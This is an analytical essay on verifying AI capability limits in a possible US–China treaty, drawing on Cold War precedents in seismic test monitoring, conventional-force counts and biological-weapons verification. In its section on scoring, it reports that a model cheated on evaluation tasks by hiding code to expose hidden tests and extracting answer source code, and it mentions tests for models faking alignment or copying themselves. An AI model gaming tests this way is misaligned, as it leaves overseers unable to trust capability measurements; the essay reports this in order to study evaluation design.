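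The agreement did not bring a lower limit in the short term, although Reagan had promised in 1986 that talks on further restrictions would follow. The Bush administration told the Senate that it first needed a period of experience with the new rules, and gave no end date. The Office of Technology Assessment already thought that existing methods could monitor a limit of ten kilotons, and suggested building a seismic network that would let the two governments lower the limit in steps as they gained confidence in the network. Van der Vink and Paine expected the precedent for intrusive inspection to help with a complete ban. That hope was partly reasonable, since governments negotiated a ban in the following years.

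Soviet teams measured two American explosions under the new rules before American testing stopped in 1992. The Americans had demanded such access for years but never used it, because the last Soviet test took place on 24 October 1990, seven weeks before the treaty entered into force.

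## Other arms talks in which technical experts met first

Leaders set the 150-kiloton limit before working out how to measure it, so precedents for the measurement-first proposal have to come from other talks. Before there was a treaty, scientists met in 1958, and again from 1976, to study how to detect nuclear tests. Biologists and officials did the same for biological weapons in the 1990s. In talks on armies in Europe, by contrast, governments tried to agree on the numbers first and failed for more than a decade.

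### One explosion and a control system

In the late 1950s the United States refused to stop nuclear testing until a control system existed, while the Soviet Union wanted a ban first. President Eisenhower proposed that scientists work out the controls. According to Barth's *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, at first dismissed this as a delaying tactic and said that experts could not solve a political problem. Eisenhower replied in April 1958 that such studies were "the necessary preliminaries to putting political decisions actually into effect". *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996) reports that Moscow took this to mean that a ban was coming and the experts would fill in the details, while Washington meant that the experts would find out whether a ban was possible. An exchange of "best practices"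 for testing AI leaves room for the same misunderstanding.

The Conference of Experts met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August 1958. Eight countries sent scientists, but Scoville's *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, which the CIA later declassified, called it in effect a meeting between the Soviet Union and the West. The scientists soon agreed on how to detect explosions in the air and the sea. Underground tests were much harder, because the only data came from a single American explosion, the 1.7-kiloton Rainier.

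The experts agreed to distinguish explosions from earthquakes by the direction of the first ground movement. An explosion pushes the ground outwards in every direction, so every distant station should record an upward first movement, while an earthquake should produce a downward one at some stations. The number of stations needed depended on the smallest test they had to identify. The Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110 control posts. Two American physicists calculated that identifying 90% of events of one kiloton or more would take about 650 stations. William Penney, the head of the British delegation, suggested a compromise of 160 to 170 posts on land and ten ships, which he expected to identify 90% of events of five kilotons or more. Both sides accepted it.

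Some earthquakes would still look like five-kiloton explosions. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What are the Prospects for a Nuclear Test Ban?* quotes the experts' estimate of 20 to 100 a year on the continents. The experts said that inspectors would visit the suspicious ones, but they did not agree on who would send the inspectors. The West wanted an inspection of every unidentified event, while the Soviet side wanted a commission to decide each case, with a veto for each member.

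Even so, the experts called a "workable and effective control system" technically feasible. The day after the conference ended, Eisenhower proposed negotiations on a ban, to begin on 31 October, and offered to suspend American tests for a year. The resulting pause lasted until the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961. Of the four cases, this is the best example of technical agreement changing what governments did, although Eisenhower already leaned towards a ban.

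### How the agreement came apart

The experts' agreement lasted less than five months. In October 1958 the United States set off more underground explosions in Nevada, which produced weaker seismic signals than Rainier had led the experts to expect. On 5 January 1959 the American negotiator told his Soviet counterpart that the Geneva system could reliably identify explosions only down to about 20 kilotons, not five. Carl Romney, a US Air Force seismologist, told Congress that between 700 and 3,000 earthquakes a year would look like five-kiloton explosions. James Fisk, who had led the American experts in Geneva, told officials in Washington that the new data were considerably more reliable than the Rainier data, according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group*. By 22 January the British prime minister had told Parliament that new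 information threw doubt on the system (Hansard (1959)).

Matters got worse when Albert Latter, a physicist at RAND, calculated that a country could hide a test by exploding the bomb in a large enough underground cavity, which would make the seismic signal up to 300 times weaker. An American review panel thought a factor of ten more likely. The 1958 conference had not considered deliberate evasion, which made its work easy for critics of a ban to attack.

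For months the Soviet side refused to consider the Nevada data because the seismographs were not exactly the type the experts had specified in 1958. Fisk answered that no existing instrument, including the Soviet ones, met the specification. A protocol for testing AI could cause the same problem if it described the harness in great detail. Either government could then reject an unwelcome result because the tester had used a slightly different harness.

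Scientists from both countries met again in November and December 1959 to go over the data. They fitted the same kind of formula that seismologists later used for the 150-kiloton limit, relating magnitude M to yield q:

- American version: M = 3.65 + log₁₀ q
- Soviet version: M = 4.2 + ⅔ log₁₀ q

The two sides used data from largely the same explosions. The Soviet scientists left out the smaller ones, recalculated some magnitudes, and excluded stations between 1,100 and 2,500 kilometres away, where the Earth's structure weakens the waves. The Americans insisted on using every reading. For a one-kiloton test, the American formula gives a magnitude of 3.65 and the Soviet one 4.2. Weak earthquakes are far more common than strong ones, so this small gap led to very different estimates of how many earthquakes a year were at least as strong as a one-kiloton test. The Americans estimated 25,000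 and the Soviet scientists 3,000.

Barth found that every scientist's position matched his nationality. Hans Bethe, a prominent American supporter of a ban, presented the theory of muffled explosions alongside Latter, who opposed a ban. Yet Barth found no instruction telling the Americans to stress disagreement, and no evidence that the Soviet scientists disbelieved their own arguments. The data were thin enough that scientists could honestly interpret them in ways that suited their governments.

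Later measurements supported neither side fully. By 1981 seismologists had a formula for Nevada that puts a one-kiloton explosion at magnitude 3.92, almost exactly halfway between the two earlier figures, though the magnitude scales may not match perfectly. The American estimate that mattered most for the treaty was far too high. Romney had expected 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China that nobody could tell apart from a five-kiloton test, but by the early 1970s it was clear that the true number was about zero.

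### What the mistake cost

The error affected the argument over inspections. In 1960 the United States wanted to inspect about 30% of unidentified events, which it took to mean 20 visits a year to the Soviet Union. As a new research programme found fewer Soviet earthquakes than expected, the demand fell to between eight and ten. The American figure started from a calculation, although Daley treats the dispute over the number of inspections as political. With accurate data in 1960, Washington would have had much less reason to ask for 20.

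The partial ban of 1963 contained no verification provisions. Richards and Zavales say the perceived weakness of seismology "helped strongly to prevent" a complete ban when the leaders of all three nuclear powers apparently favoured one. They also describe political obstacles that better seismology would not have removed. The Pentagon was sceptical throughout, the Soviet Union had secretly prepared its 1961 test series during the pause, and a complete ban would probably not have won enough votes in the US Senate even if the two sides had agreed on the number of inspections.

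The failure did produce better science. The US government increased its funding for seismology more than thirtyfold in the early 1960s and built a worldwide network of about 125 standard stations. Nobody ever built the Geneva system. By the late 1960s seismologists could still monitor a ban as well as Washington had wanted in 1963, but the diplomatic opening had passed.

### Twenty years of seismic trials

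In the 1970s, governments still disagreed about whether anyone could verify a complete ban on nuclear tests. Sweden proposed a standing technical group to make at least some progress, according to the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium (2019). Two Swedish researchers, Ola Dahlman and Hans Israelsson, had concluded from a 1973 meeting that occasional gatherings of experts would lead to nothing concrete. In July 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva set up the Group of Scientific Experts, with members from both Cold War blocs and from neutral countries.

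*The GSE Story* (Console, 2025), a history by the Italian member, describes the group's task as specifying a global network of seismic stations, the links between them, and the centres that would process the data. The group did not have to decide whether the network would be good enough for a treaty, the judgement on which the experts of 1958 had failed.

The group first designed a system for routine reports short enough to send by telex. Each station would report the arrival time, strength and frequency of every signal it detected, typically ten or more a day, over the network that weather services already used. Countries could request the full recording of any event that interested them. The group tested the system three times, in 1984, in 1991 and from 1995 to 2000. The tests relied mainly on natural earthquakes, so no country had to set off a bomb or answer an accusation.

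The design changed with the technology and the politics. In 1986 the Soviet Union proposed exchanging full recordings, and by 1988 the group was planning a trial and a new design around them, according to its 1988 report to the Conference on Disarmament. Experimental data centres in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and Arlington, Virginia, analysed the data from the 1991 trial. More than 50 countries took part in the third trial, and a prototype centre in Arlington catalogued 99,212 seismic events. The centre's software later went to the treaty organisation in Vienna. A Chinese expert had joined the group by 1986, ten years before China signed the treaty.

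### What the trials contributed to the treaty

For most of those years no treaty was in sight. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain negotiated on a complete ban from 1977 to 1980 without reaching agreement, and the Reagan administration did not want a ban. Political changes then improved the prospects. The Soviet Union collapsed, and in 1993 President Clinton decided to maintain American weapons without test explosions and extended a testing moratorium. Russia and Britain followed, which opened the way to serious negotiations, according to Goldblat (2021).

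Talks on the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty began in January 1994. Under their mandate, reproduced by the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group, negotiators had to take the seismologists' work into account. Chinese and French policy delayed the talks more than any technical problem did. China wanted to complete a series of tests, and France wanted to keep the option of testing until it had elected a new president. The UN General Assembly adopted the treaty on 10 September 1996 by 158 votes to 3.

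Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna, three Norwegian seismologists who took part, write in *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban* that the negotiators used a "window of political opportunity" and drew heavily on the group's results. They spent two decades on the project and are likely to value it, but the negotiating mandate supports their account. Participants in a later review at Wilton Park (2019), a British conference centre, concluded that technical work is worth pursuing while political progress is stalled.

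The treaty also provides for three monitoring networks that had not had the twenty years of testing the group gave the seismic network. They detect sound in the air, sound in the sea, and radioactive particles and gases. The negotiators largely modelled them on the seismic network. So a network did not need long trials to be included in the treaty, though having one well-tested design probably made the others easier to agree on. The group's work most likely shortened the negotiations and improved the result, but it is hard to find a government that accepted the ban because of that work.

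The agreed method has outlasted several changes of government. By November 2021 the treaty organisation had certified 303 of 337 planned facilities, and its network has detected all six North Korean nuclear tests. The organisation supplies data, but each member state decides whether a suspicious event was a violation. The experts could therefore agree on what the network does without agreeing on a rule for judging compliance.

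None of this has brought the treaty into force, which requires ratification by 44 named countries. The US Senate rejected it 51 to 48 in 1999, and some opponents still argued that small tests could escape detection. *Unfinished Business* (2009), a book on the negotiations from the UN research institute UNIDIR, attributes the delay to political and institutional obstacles.

### Soldiers and tanks

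The talks on conventional forces began without any comparable technical preparation. NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact opened negotiations in Vienna in October 1973 on reducing their armies in central Europe. NATO wanted to limit each side to 700,000 ground troops, and in 1978 the Pact accepted that limit in principle.

By then the two sides were stuck on how many troops the Pact had. In June 1976 it had declared 805,000 ground troops in the area, and NATO believed the true figure was more than 150,000 higher. The Pact needed to withdraw about 105,000 soldiers by its own count and more than 250,000 by NATO's. Part of the gap may have come from counting rules, since each alliance used soldiers for some jobs that civilians did in the other, and part may have come from deception. Neither alliance could inspect the other's barracks to check the count.

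The negotiators made agreement on troop figures a condition for a treaty, but for years they could not agree. In December 1985 NATO dropped the condition. It proposed that 5,000 American and 11,500 Soviet soldiers leave first, after which both sides would freeze their forces and allow 30 inspections a year. The Warsaw Pact objected to the inspections, and the talks closed in February 1989 without a treaty. This suggests that the dispute over figures was not the main obstacle.

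A political decision came first here too. In December 1988 Mikhail Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would cut its forces by 500,000 troops without waiting for an agreement. New negotiations, covering Europe from the Atlantic to the Ural Mountains, opened in March 1989, and 22 countries signed the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe in November 1990.

The new treaty limited equipment instead of soldiers. Each alliance could keep 20,000 tanks, 30,000 other armoured combat vehicles, 20,000 artillery pieces, 6,800 combat aircraft and 2,000 attack helicopters. An inspector can count tanks in a depot, and a country can destroy surplus ones while foreigners watch, but soldiers are harder to count because they can change uniforms or go home on leave. The treaty also defines equipment by its physical properties. A battle tank, for instance, weighs at least 16.5 tonnes and has a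 gun of at least 75 millimetres that can turn in a full circle.

NATO and the Warsaw Pact began negotiating with their dispute over data unresolved. Early in 1989 NATO put its own tanks at about 16,400, while the Pact put them at about 30,700. NATO estimated that the Pact had about 51,500 tanks, while the Pact declared 59,500. The two sides were clearly counting different things, but both now wanted a limit, and they worked out common definitions during the negotiations. They also gave inspectors the right to check what each country declared.

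The parties kept arguing despite the precise definitions. Before signing, the Soviet Union moved tens of thousands of weapons east of the Urals, where the treaty did not apply. After signing, it claimed that the equipment of three army divisions was exempt because it now belonged to coastal defence. The parties settled that dispute in June 1991, and the treaty took effect in 1992. Russia stopped observing it in 2007 and formally withdrew in 2023. Inspectors could count tanks accurately for years, but this did not keep Russia in the treaty once Moscow no longer wanted the limit.

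The case supports choosing a unit that inspectors can count, as advocates of limits on training compute propose. It is also evidence against requiring agreement on disputed figures before negotiating. But it is weak evidence that the choice of unit produced the treaty, because Soviet policy changed at the same time.

### The review of biological verification

The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975 with no inspection system. It bans biological agents in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification. The same equipment can grow bacteria for a vaccine or a weapon, so inspectors would have to judge intent.

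In September 1991 the member states of the Biological Weapons Convention asked a group of government experts to examine possible verification measures from a scientific and technical standpoint. The group met four times between March 1992 and September 1993, under the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth. It assessed 21 measures, from monitoring scientific publications to inspecting sites.

The experts agreed on a report concluding that no single measure could establish whether a country was complying, but that some combinations could be useful to varying degrees, by making countries' activities more transparent and so raising confidence. This finding was much more cautious than the one in Geneva in 1958, and no new experiment overturned it. It left each government free to decide how much confidence it needed. Supporters of inspections could read it as a reason to negotiate, while sceptics could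 read it as an admission that cheating could not be reliably detected.

The report led to negotiations. A special conference considered it in September 1994 and set up a group to draft a legally binding agreement. Talks ran from 1995 to 2001. The draft would have required countries to declare relevant facilities and accept visits to them, and would have allowed investigations of suspected violations.

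On 25 July 2001 the United States announced that it could not support the draft, even with changes. Its delegate, Donald Mahley, argued that the agreement would not improve America's ability to verify compliance and would put national security and confidential business information at risk. Other governments had reservations too, but most American allies wanted to continue. The talks stopped without the United States.

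The technical review clearly helped to start the drafting, because governments had made its report the basis for the next decision, but it didn't create a shared standard of proof. American policy also changed with each president. The first Bush administration doubted that anyone could verify compliance with the convention, the Clinton administration supported the negotiations, and the second Bush administration ended them. Most of the doubts that the United States stated in 2001 were ones the experts had left unresolved in 1993.

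### Comparing the cases

| Talks | What experts had settled | Did leaders want a limit? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear tests, 1958 | A network of about 170 posts, based on one test | Largely yes, against strong opposition in Washington | Reopened within five months; partial ban in 1963 |
| Seismic trials, from 1976 | Data formats and a network design, revised through three trials | Not until the early 1990s | Used in the 1996 treaty, which is not in force |
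| Forces in Europe, from 1973 | Nothing; troop figures stayed in dispute | In principle only, until about 1988 | No treaty on troops; equipment treaty in 1990 |
| Biological weapons, 1992–93 | 21 measures, none sufficient alone | Divided, and Washington changed its mind | Draft rejected in 2001 |

Expert agreement lasted longest where the experts agreed on how to collect and share data and then practised doing it. It broke down fastest in 1958, when they declared a monitoring system effective based on one explosion, so any later measurement could become a political issue. The biological review avoided this problem by making only modest claims, but its findings were too weak to hold a reluctant government to anything.

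In all four cases, technical agreement alone did not bring a government to accept a lasting limit it had firmly refused. The closest example is Eisenhower's offer to suspend testing, which came a day after the experts' report. The treaties of 1990 and 1996 came within about three years of a change in what leaders wanted. There is somewhat better evidence that poor measurement can prevent a limit. Between 1959 and 1963, estimates of undetectable tests, which turned out to be far too high, strengthened opponents of a ban that leaders were inclined to accept.

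These four cases can't be used to estimate how often technical talks succeed, because they were chosen to differ from one another and to include failures. They are also well documented partly because they were important. Experts may have met quietly on other subjects and reached agreements that had no effect, and few people would have written histories of those meetings.

The seismic trials are the most useful precedent for the US–China dialogue. American and Chinese testers could hold regular joint trials on openly available models and publish both sets of results, without yet declaring the method good enough for a treaty. But the seismologists had 18 years before negotiators needed their work, and the rock they studied, unlike AI models, did not change between trials.

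## Whether a dangerous capability can be given a number and a limit

American and Soviet officials could negotiate limits in kilotons because physicists had long agreed on how to define the energy of an explosion. Nobody has defined a comparable quantity for an AI model's ability to help a terrorist or break into a power company. Policymakers usually begin with a phrase, such as "significant help to a novice building a weapon". To enforce it, they must choose a test to stand in for the phrase, decide how to score it, set a limit on the score, and write a rule for judging compliance in doubtful cases, and a mistake at any step carries over into the next.

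### From a phrase to a test

"Significant help" implies a comparison with what the novice could do without the model. Specialists call the difference *uplift*. The most direct way to measure it is an experiment with people. Evaluators would give half of a group of novices the model and the other half only a search engine, then ask everyone to complete a harmless laboratory task that takes the same skills as making a pathogen. If 5% of the people without the model succeed and the evaluators want to know whether the model doubles that rate, they would need about 600 people in each group to keep the chance of a wrong answer at 5% either way. They would have to repeat the experiment for the next model.

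Question sets are a much cheaper substitute. In July 2025 Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a safety organisation based in Beijing and Singapore, published a risk framework for developers. One of its red lines, or unacceptable outcomes, is "lowering barriers to acquiring and proliferating harmful biological agents". According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), the framework pairs this line with two benchmarks, WMDP-Bio and LAB-Bench, which test a model's knowledge of biology and laboratory work. But a model that answers 80% of the questions correctly may not bring a novice much closer to a weapon, because the novice also needs materials, equipment and practice. The American phrase "meaningful uplift" has the same weakness. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) finds that it identifies the right danger but lacks the numerical definition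 that consistent enforcement needs.

A *risk model* tries to connect the test to the harm. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, calculate the expected harm from each type of attack as

expected harm = number of attempts × chance of success × harm per success

and take the AI's contribution to be the difference between the totals with and without it. For an attack with several stages, they multiply the chances of getting through each one. An attacker with an 80% chance at each of five stages succeeds 33% of the time. If a model raises each chance to 90%, the attacker succeeds 59% of the time. A modest gain in each separate skill can therefore nearly double the number of successful attacks.

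The inputs to this formula are very uncertain. Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Laws in California and New York define a catastrophic AI risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage. A model that increased cybercrime losses by 0.2% would add $1 billion a year, too little to detect in so rough an estimate. The comparison with the legal threshold is loose, because the Californian law counts damage from a single incident, not a yearly total. Anterola and colleagues describe their cyber figures as illustrations and conclude that the evidence on biological weapons is too thin to support any number.

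Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) coordinates a ten-member international network on AI evaluation, which includes the United States but not China. The members already cooperate on testing, but AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists whether a test needs a risk model among the questions they have yet to settle.

### What each country calls dangerous

In the United States, the most detailed public definitions come from companies. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, compares the policies of twelve developers, none of them Chinese, and finds capability thresholds in nine. The companies rarely show how they chose these thresholds. For example, the Future of Life Institute (2025), an advocacy group, found that OpenAI does not explain how it defined its thresholds. The US government's cyber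 benchmark is classified, so outsiders cannot compare it with anything.

China's official AI Safety Governance Framework is not binding. TC260 wrote it with research institutes and companies, under the guidance of the internet regulator, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The Shanghai framework is much closer in form to the American company policies.

| Danger | American companies | Chinese documents | Tests attached |
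|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | OpenAI: automating attacks on "reasonably hardened targets". Google DeepMind: enough help to cause additional harm "at severe scale". Anthropic: no threshold | Shanghai framework: helping human attackers, and attacks by AI alone | Companies: mostly their own, unpublished. Shanghai: hacking exercises and simulated networks |
| Biological and chemical | Uplift to people trying to make weapons | TC260: terrorists gaining weapons knowledge. Shanghai: lower barriers to harmful agents | Shanghai: questions on dangerous knowledge and laboratory errors |
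| Autonomy | Automation of AI research | TC260: AI that gains resources, copies itself or seeks power. Shanghai: self-replication, "uncontrolled AI R&D" | METR: time horizon. Shanghai: copying itself to other machines, unsafe habits in agents |

Chinese and American definitions are closest on cyber. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a report from Shanghai AI Laboratory, distinguishes AI that helps a human attacker from AI that carries out an attack alone, and credits Google for the distinction. The researchers test the first ability with hacking exercises, in which a model must find a hidden piece of text on a server, and the second with 32 simulated environments. They report on 13 models, eight Chinese and five American. A joint US–Chinese working group could start from these tests with little argument over what they are for.

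Yet American companies do not agree on thresholds for cyber capabilities. OpenAI has a higher level, "Critical", for a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. Neither Google DeepMind nor Anthropic has an equivalent. Anthropic postponed setting a cyber threshold and then dropped the category in February 2026, though it still runs tests. Anterola and colleagues judge that OpenAI's lower level and Google DeepMind's threshold describe roughly the same harm. But OpenAI's level depends on what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's threshold depends on the harm that results. A powerful model given only to a few trusted security firms might therefore cross OpenAI's line without crossing Google DeepMind's.

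Both countries fear that AI could help people acquire biological and chemical weapons, but they measure different things. The 2025 version of TC260's framework warned that terrorists could gain knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons through AI (Sheehan and Singer, 2025, *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*). It recommended keeping sensitive data out of training. That approach addresses what a model knows, while uplift concerns what a person achieves with it, and a model might know a great deal without being good at teaching it. Chinese companies have also promised to assess misuse in "frontier fields", which may refer to catastrophic misuse, but the phrase sets no threshold.

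On autonomy, some of the agreement is only in the wording. American companies worry that models could sharply speed up AI research. Anterola and colleagues think one test could cover the language OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind use, by measuring the usual pace of AI progress and checking whether a new model breaks the trend. Under the heading of AI research and development, Liu and colleagues instead examine whether agents pick up unsafe habits as they add to their own memory and tools, and whether models only pretend to share their developers' goals. Two governments could therefore sign an agreement on "dangerous AI R&D" and mean different things by it.

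The two countries have more common ground on loss of control. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) opens by warning that AI shows signs of improving itself at an accelerating pace, perhaps beyond what people can predict or control. Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’* reports that Chinese regulators named "operational loss of control" as a security risk for AI agents in May 2026, and that China has begun drafting a mandatory safety standard for agents. It also quotes Brian Tse, who runs Concordia AI, as saying that experts in the two countries "largely agree on AI risks" but differ on how they frame and rank them.

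That difference could matter in a negotiation. The Korean writer 최 notes that version 3.0 lists supply cuts caused by other countries' export controls among AI's inherent safety risks. If the two governments tried to adopt a single list of risks, they would soon be arguing about chips again. The governments also grade risks by different criteria. The 2025 version of TC260's framework considers how intelligent a system is, what it is used for and how widely it is used. A hacking score would mainly inform the first criterion, so the same model could fall into different grades depending on its use. But Chinese experts may be open to a more American approach. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), a report with contributors from Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and several Western institutions, calls for capability thresholds set in advance for the most serious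 dangers, and for evaluations that produce comparable evidence.

### One model, three scores

Even if both governments chose the same test, they might not get a single score from it. METR measures a model's *time horizon*, here the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that it completes half the time. In June 2026 METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks and found that the model often cheated. In one task it hid code in its intermediate submissions that exposed the hidden tests, and in another it extracted source code that gave away the expected answer. METR's result depended on how it scored such attempts. The last column compares each result with an imaginary treaty limit of 16 hours:

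| Cheating counts as | Estimate | 95% interval | Against a 16-hour limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Below, but the interval includes 16 |
| Nothing: the attempts are left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Above, but the interval includes 16 |
| Success | over 270 hours | none given | Above |

OpenAI would presumably cite the first row, and a rival government would cite the last. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure seems fair because the model has not done the task. But if governments set the limit because they fear hacking, a model that breaks into the scoring system has shown part of the ability they fear. Leaving the attempts out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most, even though it looks neutral. Negotiators could choose a rule in advance, but they would also have to agree on the instructions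 given to the model, because METR thinks the wording of the task and the harness can affect how often a model cheats.

Even with an agreed scoring rule, the random error would be large. If the interval of 5 to 40 hours is read as a rough probability range, there is about a three in ten chance that the true figure is above 16 hours. The top of the interval is eight times the bottom, which is three doublings. AISI estimates from METR's data that the time horizon for software tasks doubles about every 4.2 months, so three doublings take about a year, and the measurement cannot distinguish a model from one that is a year more advanced.

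METR considers none of the three figures robust. It relied on other test scores that OpenAI shared and on the long-term trend in AI progress to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its competitors. That is sensible expert judgement, but a government accused of breaking a treaty could fairly object to a finding based on the trend in other companies' models.

### Ten attempts and sixty

Random error is the easier problem, though reducing it can take many test runs. AISI built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human about 20 hours. AISI reported that in April 2026 Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and completing an average of 22 steps across all ten. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later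 version of the same model finished it in 6 of 10.

The later version succeeded twice as often, but ten attempts per version are too few to measure the difference reliably. The 95% interval for the success rate runs from about 11% to 60% for 3 successes in 10, and from about 31% to 83% for 6 in 10. If the two versions were equally capable, a gap at least this large would still occur by chance more than a third of the time. The later version was probably better, because it also finished a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, and no model had finished that one before. But a government that did not want to believe this could attribute the results on The Last Ones to luck.

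The number of attempts a treaty would need depends on the difference it has to detect. Suppose testers must tell a model with a true success rate of 30% from one with 50%, and accept a 5% chance of error each way. The usual formula gives

n ≈ [1.645 × (√(0.3 × 0.7) + √(0.5 × 0.5)) / (0.5 − 0.3)]² ≈ 62

where 1.645 is the number of standard deviations that leaves 5% of a bell curve in one tail. With 62 attempts, testers would treat 25 or more successes as evidence of the higher rate. Smaller differences cost much more to detect. Telling 40% from 50% takes about 265 attempts, and 45% from 50% about 1,080. AISI allows up to 100 million tokens, or word fragments, per attempt on its simulated networks. At that rate, 62 attempts could use 6.2 billion tokens and 1,080 could use more than 100 billion.

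Repeated attempts on one network measure a model's success rate only on that network. On AISI's two networks, the later version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones twice as often as Cooling Tower, and nobody knows which rate is closer to its success rate against a real company. The networks also have no active defenders, and the model starts with access to them. With 60 attempts, testers would get a better measure of general ability from one attempt on each of 60 different networks than from 60 on the same one, but that would require building 58 more networks.

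The score also depends on how many tokens the model may use. AISI gives models 2.5 million tokens for each of its shorter hacking tasks. This keeps results comparable over time but, AISI acknowledges, understates what the models can do. On the simulated networks, it found that performance would probably keep improving beyond 100 million tokens. A limit of "50% success" therefore means little unless the treaty also sets a token budget, and a well-funded attacker could exceed any budget the negotiators choose.

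### Who gets the benefit of the doubt

Suppose a treaty forbids the release of any model whose true success rate on an agreed network exceeds 50%, and testers make 62 attempts. If the governments require the accuser to prove a breach at the usual 95% standard, the model would have to succeed at least 39 times to establish one, and a model with a true rate of 60% would fall short of that about 63% of the time. If they instead require the developer to prove compliance at the same standard, the model could succeed at most 23 times, and a legal model with a true rate of 40% would exceed that limit about 63% of the time.

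A company that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it, but nobody can recall an *open-weight* model, one whose parameters anyone can download. In November 2026, Tse, Galeev and colleagues adapted the Shanghai framework's red lines to such models in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. They argue that an open-weight model should count as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one. Because training on a few harmful examples can undo a model's safety training, they also want developers to measure what a well-resourced team could get the model to do by training it further.

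This proposal comes from China, which is encouraging. Tse leads Concordia AI, and his co-authors include staff of Z.AI, the Chinese developer of the open-weight GLM models. They say Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages, giving it first to vetted security partners and publishing the parameters only after safety tests. As an international rule, however, a stricter standard for open models would mainly affect Chinese companies, since OpenAI and Anthropic keep their leading models closed. Parts of the framework would also be hard to enforce. Tse and colleagues would let the threshold vary with how well a society can defend itself, and they recommend an overall judgement instead of a separate test for each factor. A developer can apply such a standard, but under a treaty it could make the same model legal in one country and illegal in the other.

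A developer that must prove compliance would have to keep its model's true success rate well below the limit. To have a 95% chance of passing a test of 62 attempts, it would need a rate no higher than about 28%. With 250 attempts, the rate could be as high as about 39%. Companies would therefore have a reason to support more thorough testing, because it would let them release stronger models under the same limit.

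Both countries already have experience with acting before a limit is reached. *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024), a Chinese proposal, called for a "yellow line", an early-warning threshold below the red line, with stricter testing for models that cross it. Google DeepMind (2025) applies safeguards before a model reaches the company's thresholds, and in April 2026 it added a new type of capability level in some areas. Neither practice would be enough for a treaty, which would have to state how wide the margin below the limit is and how many attempts testers must make.

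Results between 24 and 38 successes would be inconclusive under either rule, so the treaty would need a procedure for them. If the accuser had to prove the breach, the two governments could consult, run another 62 attempts, and declare a breach if the model succeeded at least 73 times in all 124 attempts. The second round would raise the chance of catching a model with a true success rate of 60% from about 37% to about two-thirds, and the chance of wrongly accusing a model exactly at the limit from about 3% to 5%. If the treaty instead required a model to fail two separate rounds, false accusations would almost disappear, but testers would catch the 60% model only about 14% of the time.

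If companies learned to build models right at the limit, even a test with a 3% error rate, run once on each of 20 such models, would produce at least one false accusation more than 40% of the time. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty's allowance for slight, unintended breaches suggests treating a single marginal result as a reason to consult and only a pattern as a violation. But a pattern takes time to appear, and a single open-weight release may be enough to cause the harm the limit is meant to prevent.

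The governments would also have to decide whether a company may release its model while they consult. Consultation would come too late for an open-weight model that had already been released, but if companies had to wait, a government could delay a rival's product by claiming doubts about every result. A short deadline would limit such delays. A second round of tests might fit into the 30 days of early access that the American order of June 2026 encourages.

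None of these rules deals with bias in the test, so a model could pass every round and still be too dangerous to release. The treaty would need a separate way to challenge the test, with challenges due before testing starts so that nobody could wait for an unwelcome result before objecting.

### When the test wears out

Tests of AI models have been becoming too easy within months. In February 2026, Liu and colleagues reported that models consistently failed hacking exercises that needed long planning. By April, Mythos Preview had finished all 32 steps of The Last Ones. The models and tests were different, so the results do not prove a sudden jump, but negotiators drafting a treaty in February might easily have considered long attacks a distant problem.

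By May, AI models could solve nearly all of AISI's shorter hacking tasks. The longest takes a human expert about 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five every time, and solved the sixth once AISI removed the token limit. Without that limit, success rates are so high that AISI cannot calculate a time horizon, the length of task a model can complete. In November 2025 it had estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February it had revised the estimate to 4.7 months, and both models then exceeded that trend.

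If the doubling continued every 4.7 months, a test built around 8-hour tasks would need tasks of about 275 hours, or seven working weeks, after two years. AISI warns that its curve is not a prediction, but even a slower trend would leave testers without enough human experts to time on the tasks. AISI had timed people on just over a third of its tasks and had only a few timings for the longest six. It is building harder networks, some with active defences.

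A test that models already pass every time can still be used to enforce a limit. If a treaty set the limit at 50% on The Last Ones, a model that finished ten times out of ten would be over it. But existing models would be over it too, and governments are unlikely to ban products already in use. They would probably set the limit above what today's models can do, which would require a test so hard that no model could yet pass it. Nobody could then check whether the test measured the danger, because there would be no model that had passed it and could be studied outside the test.

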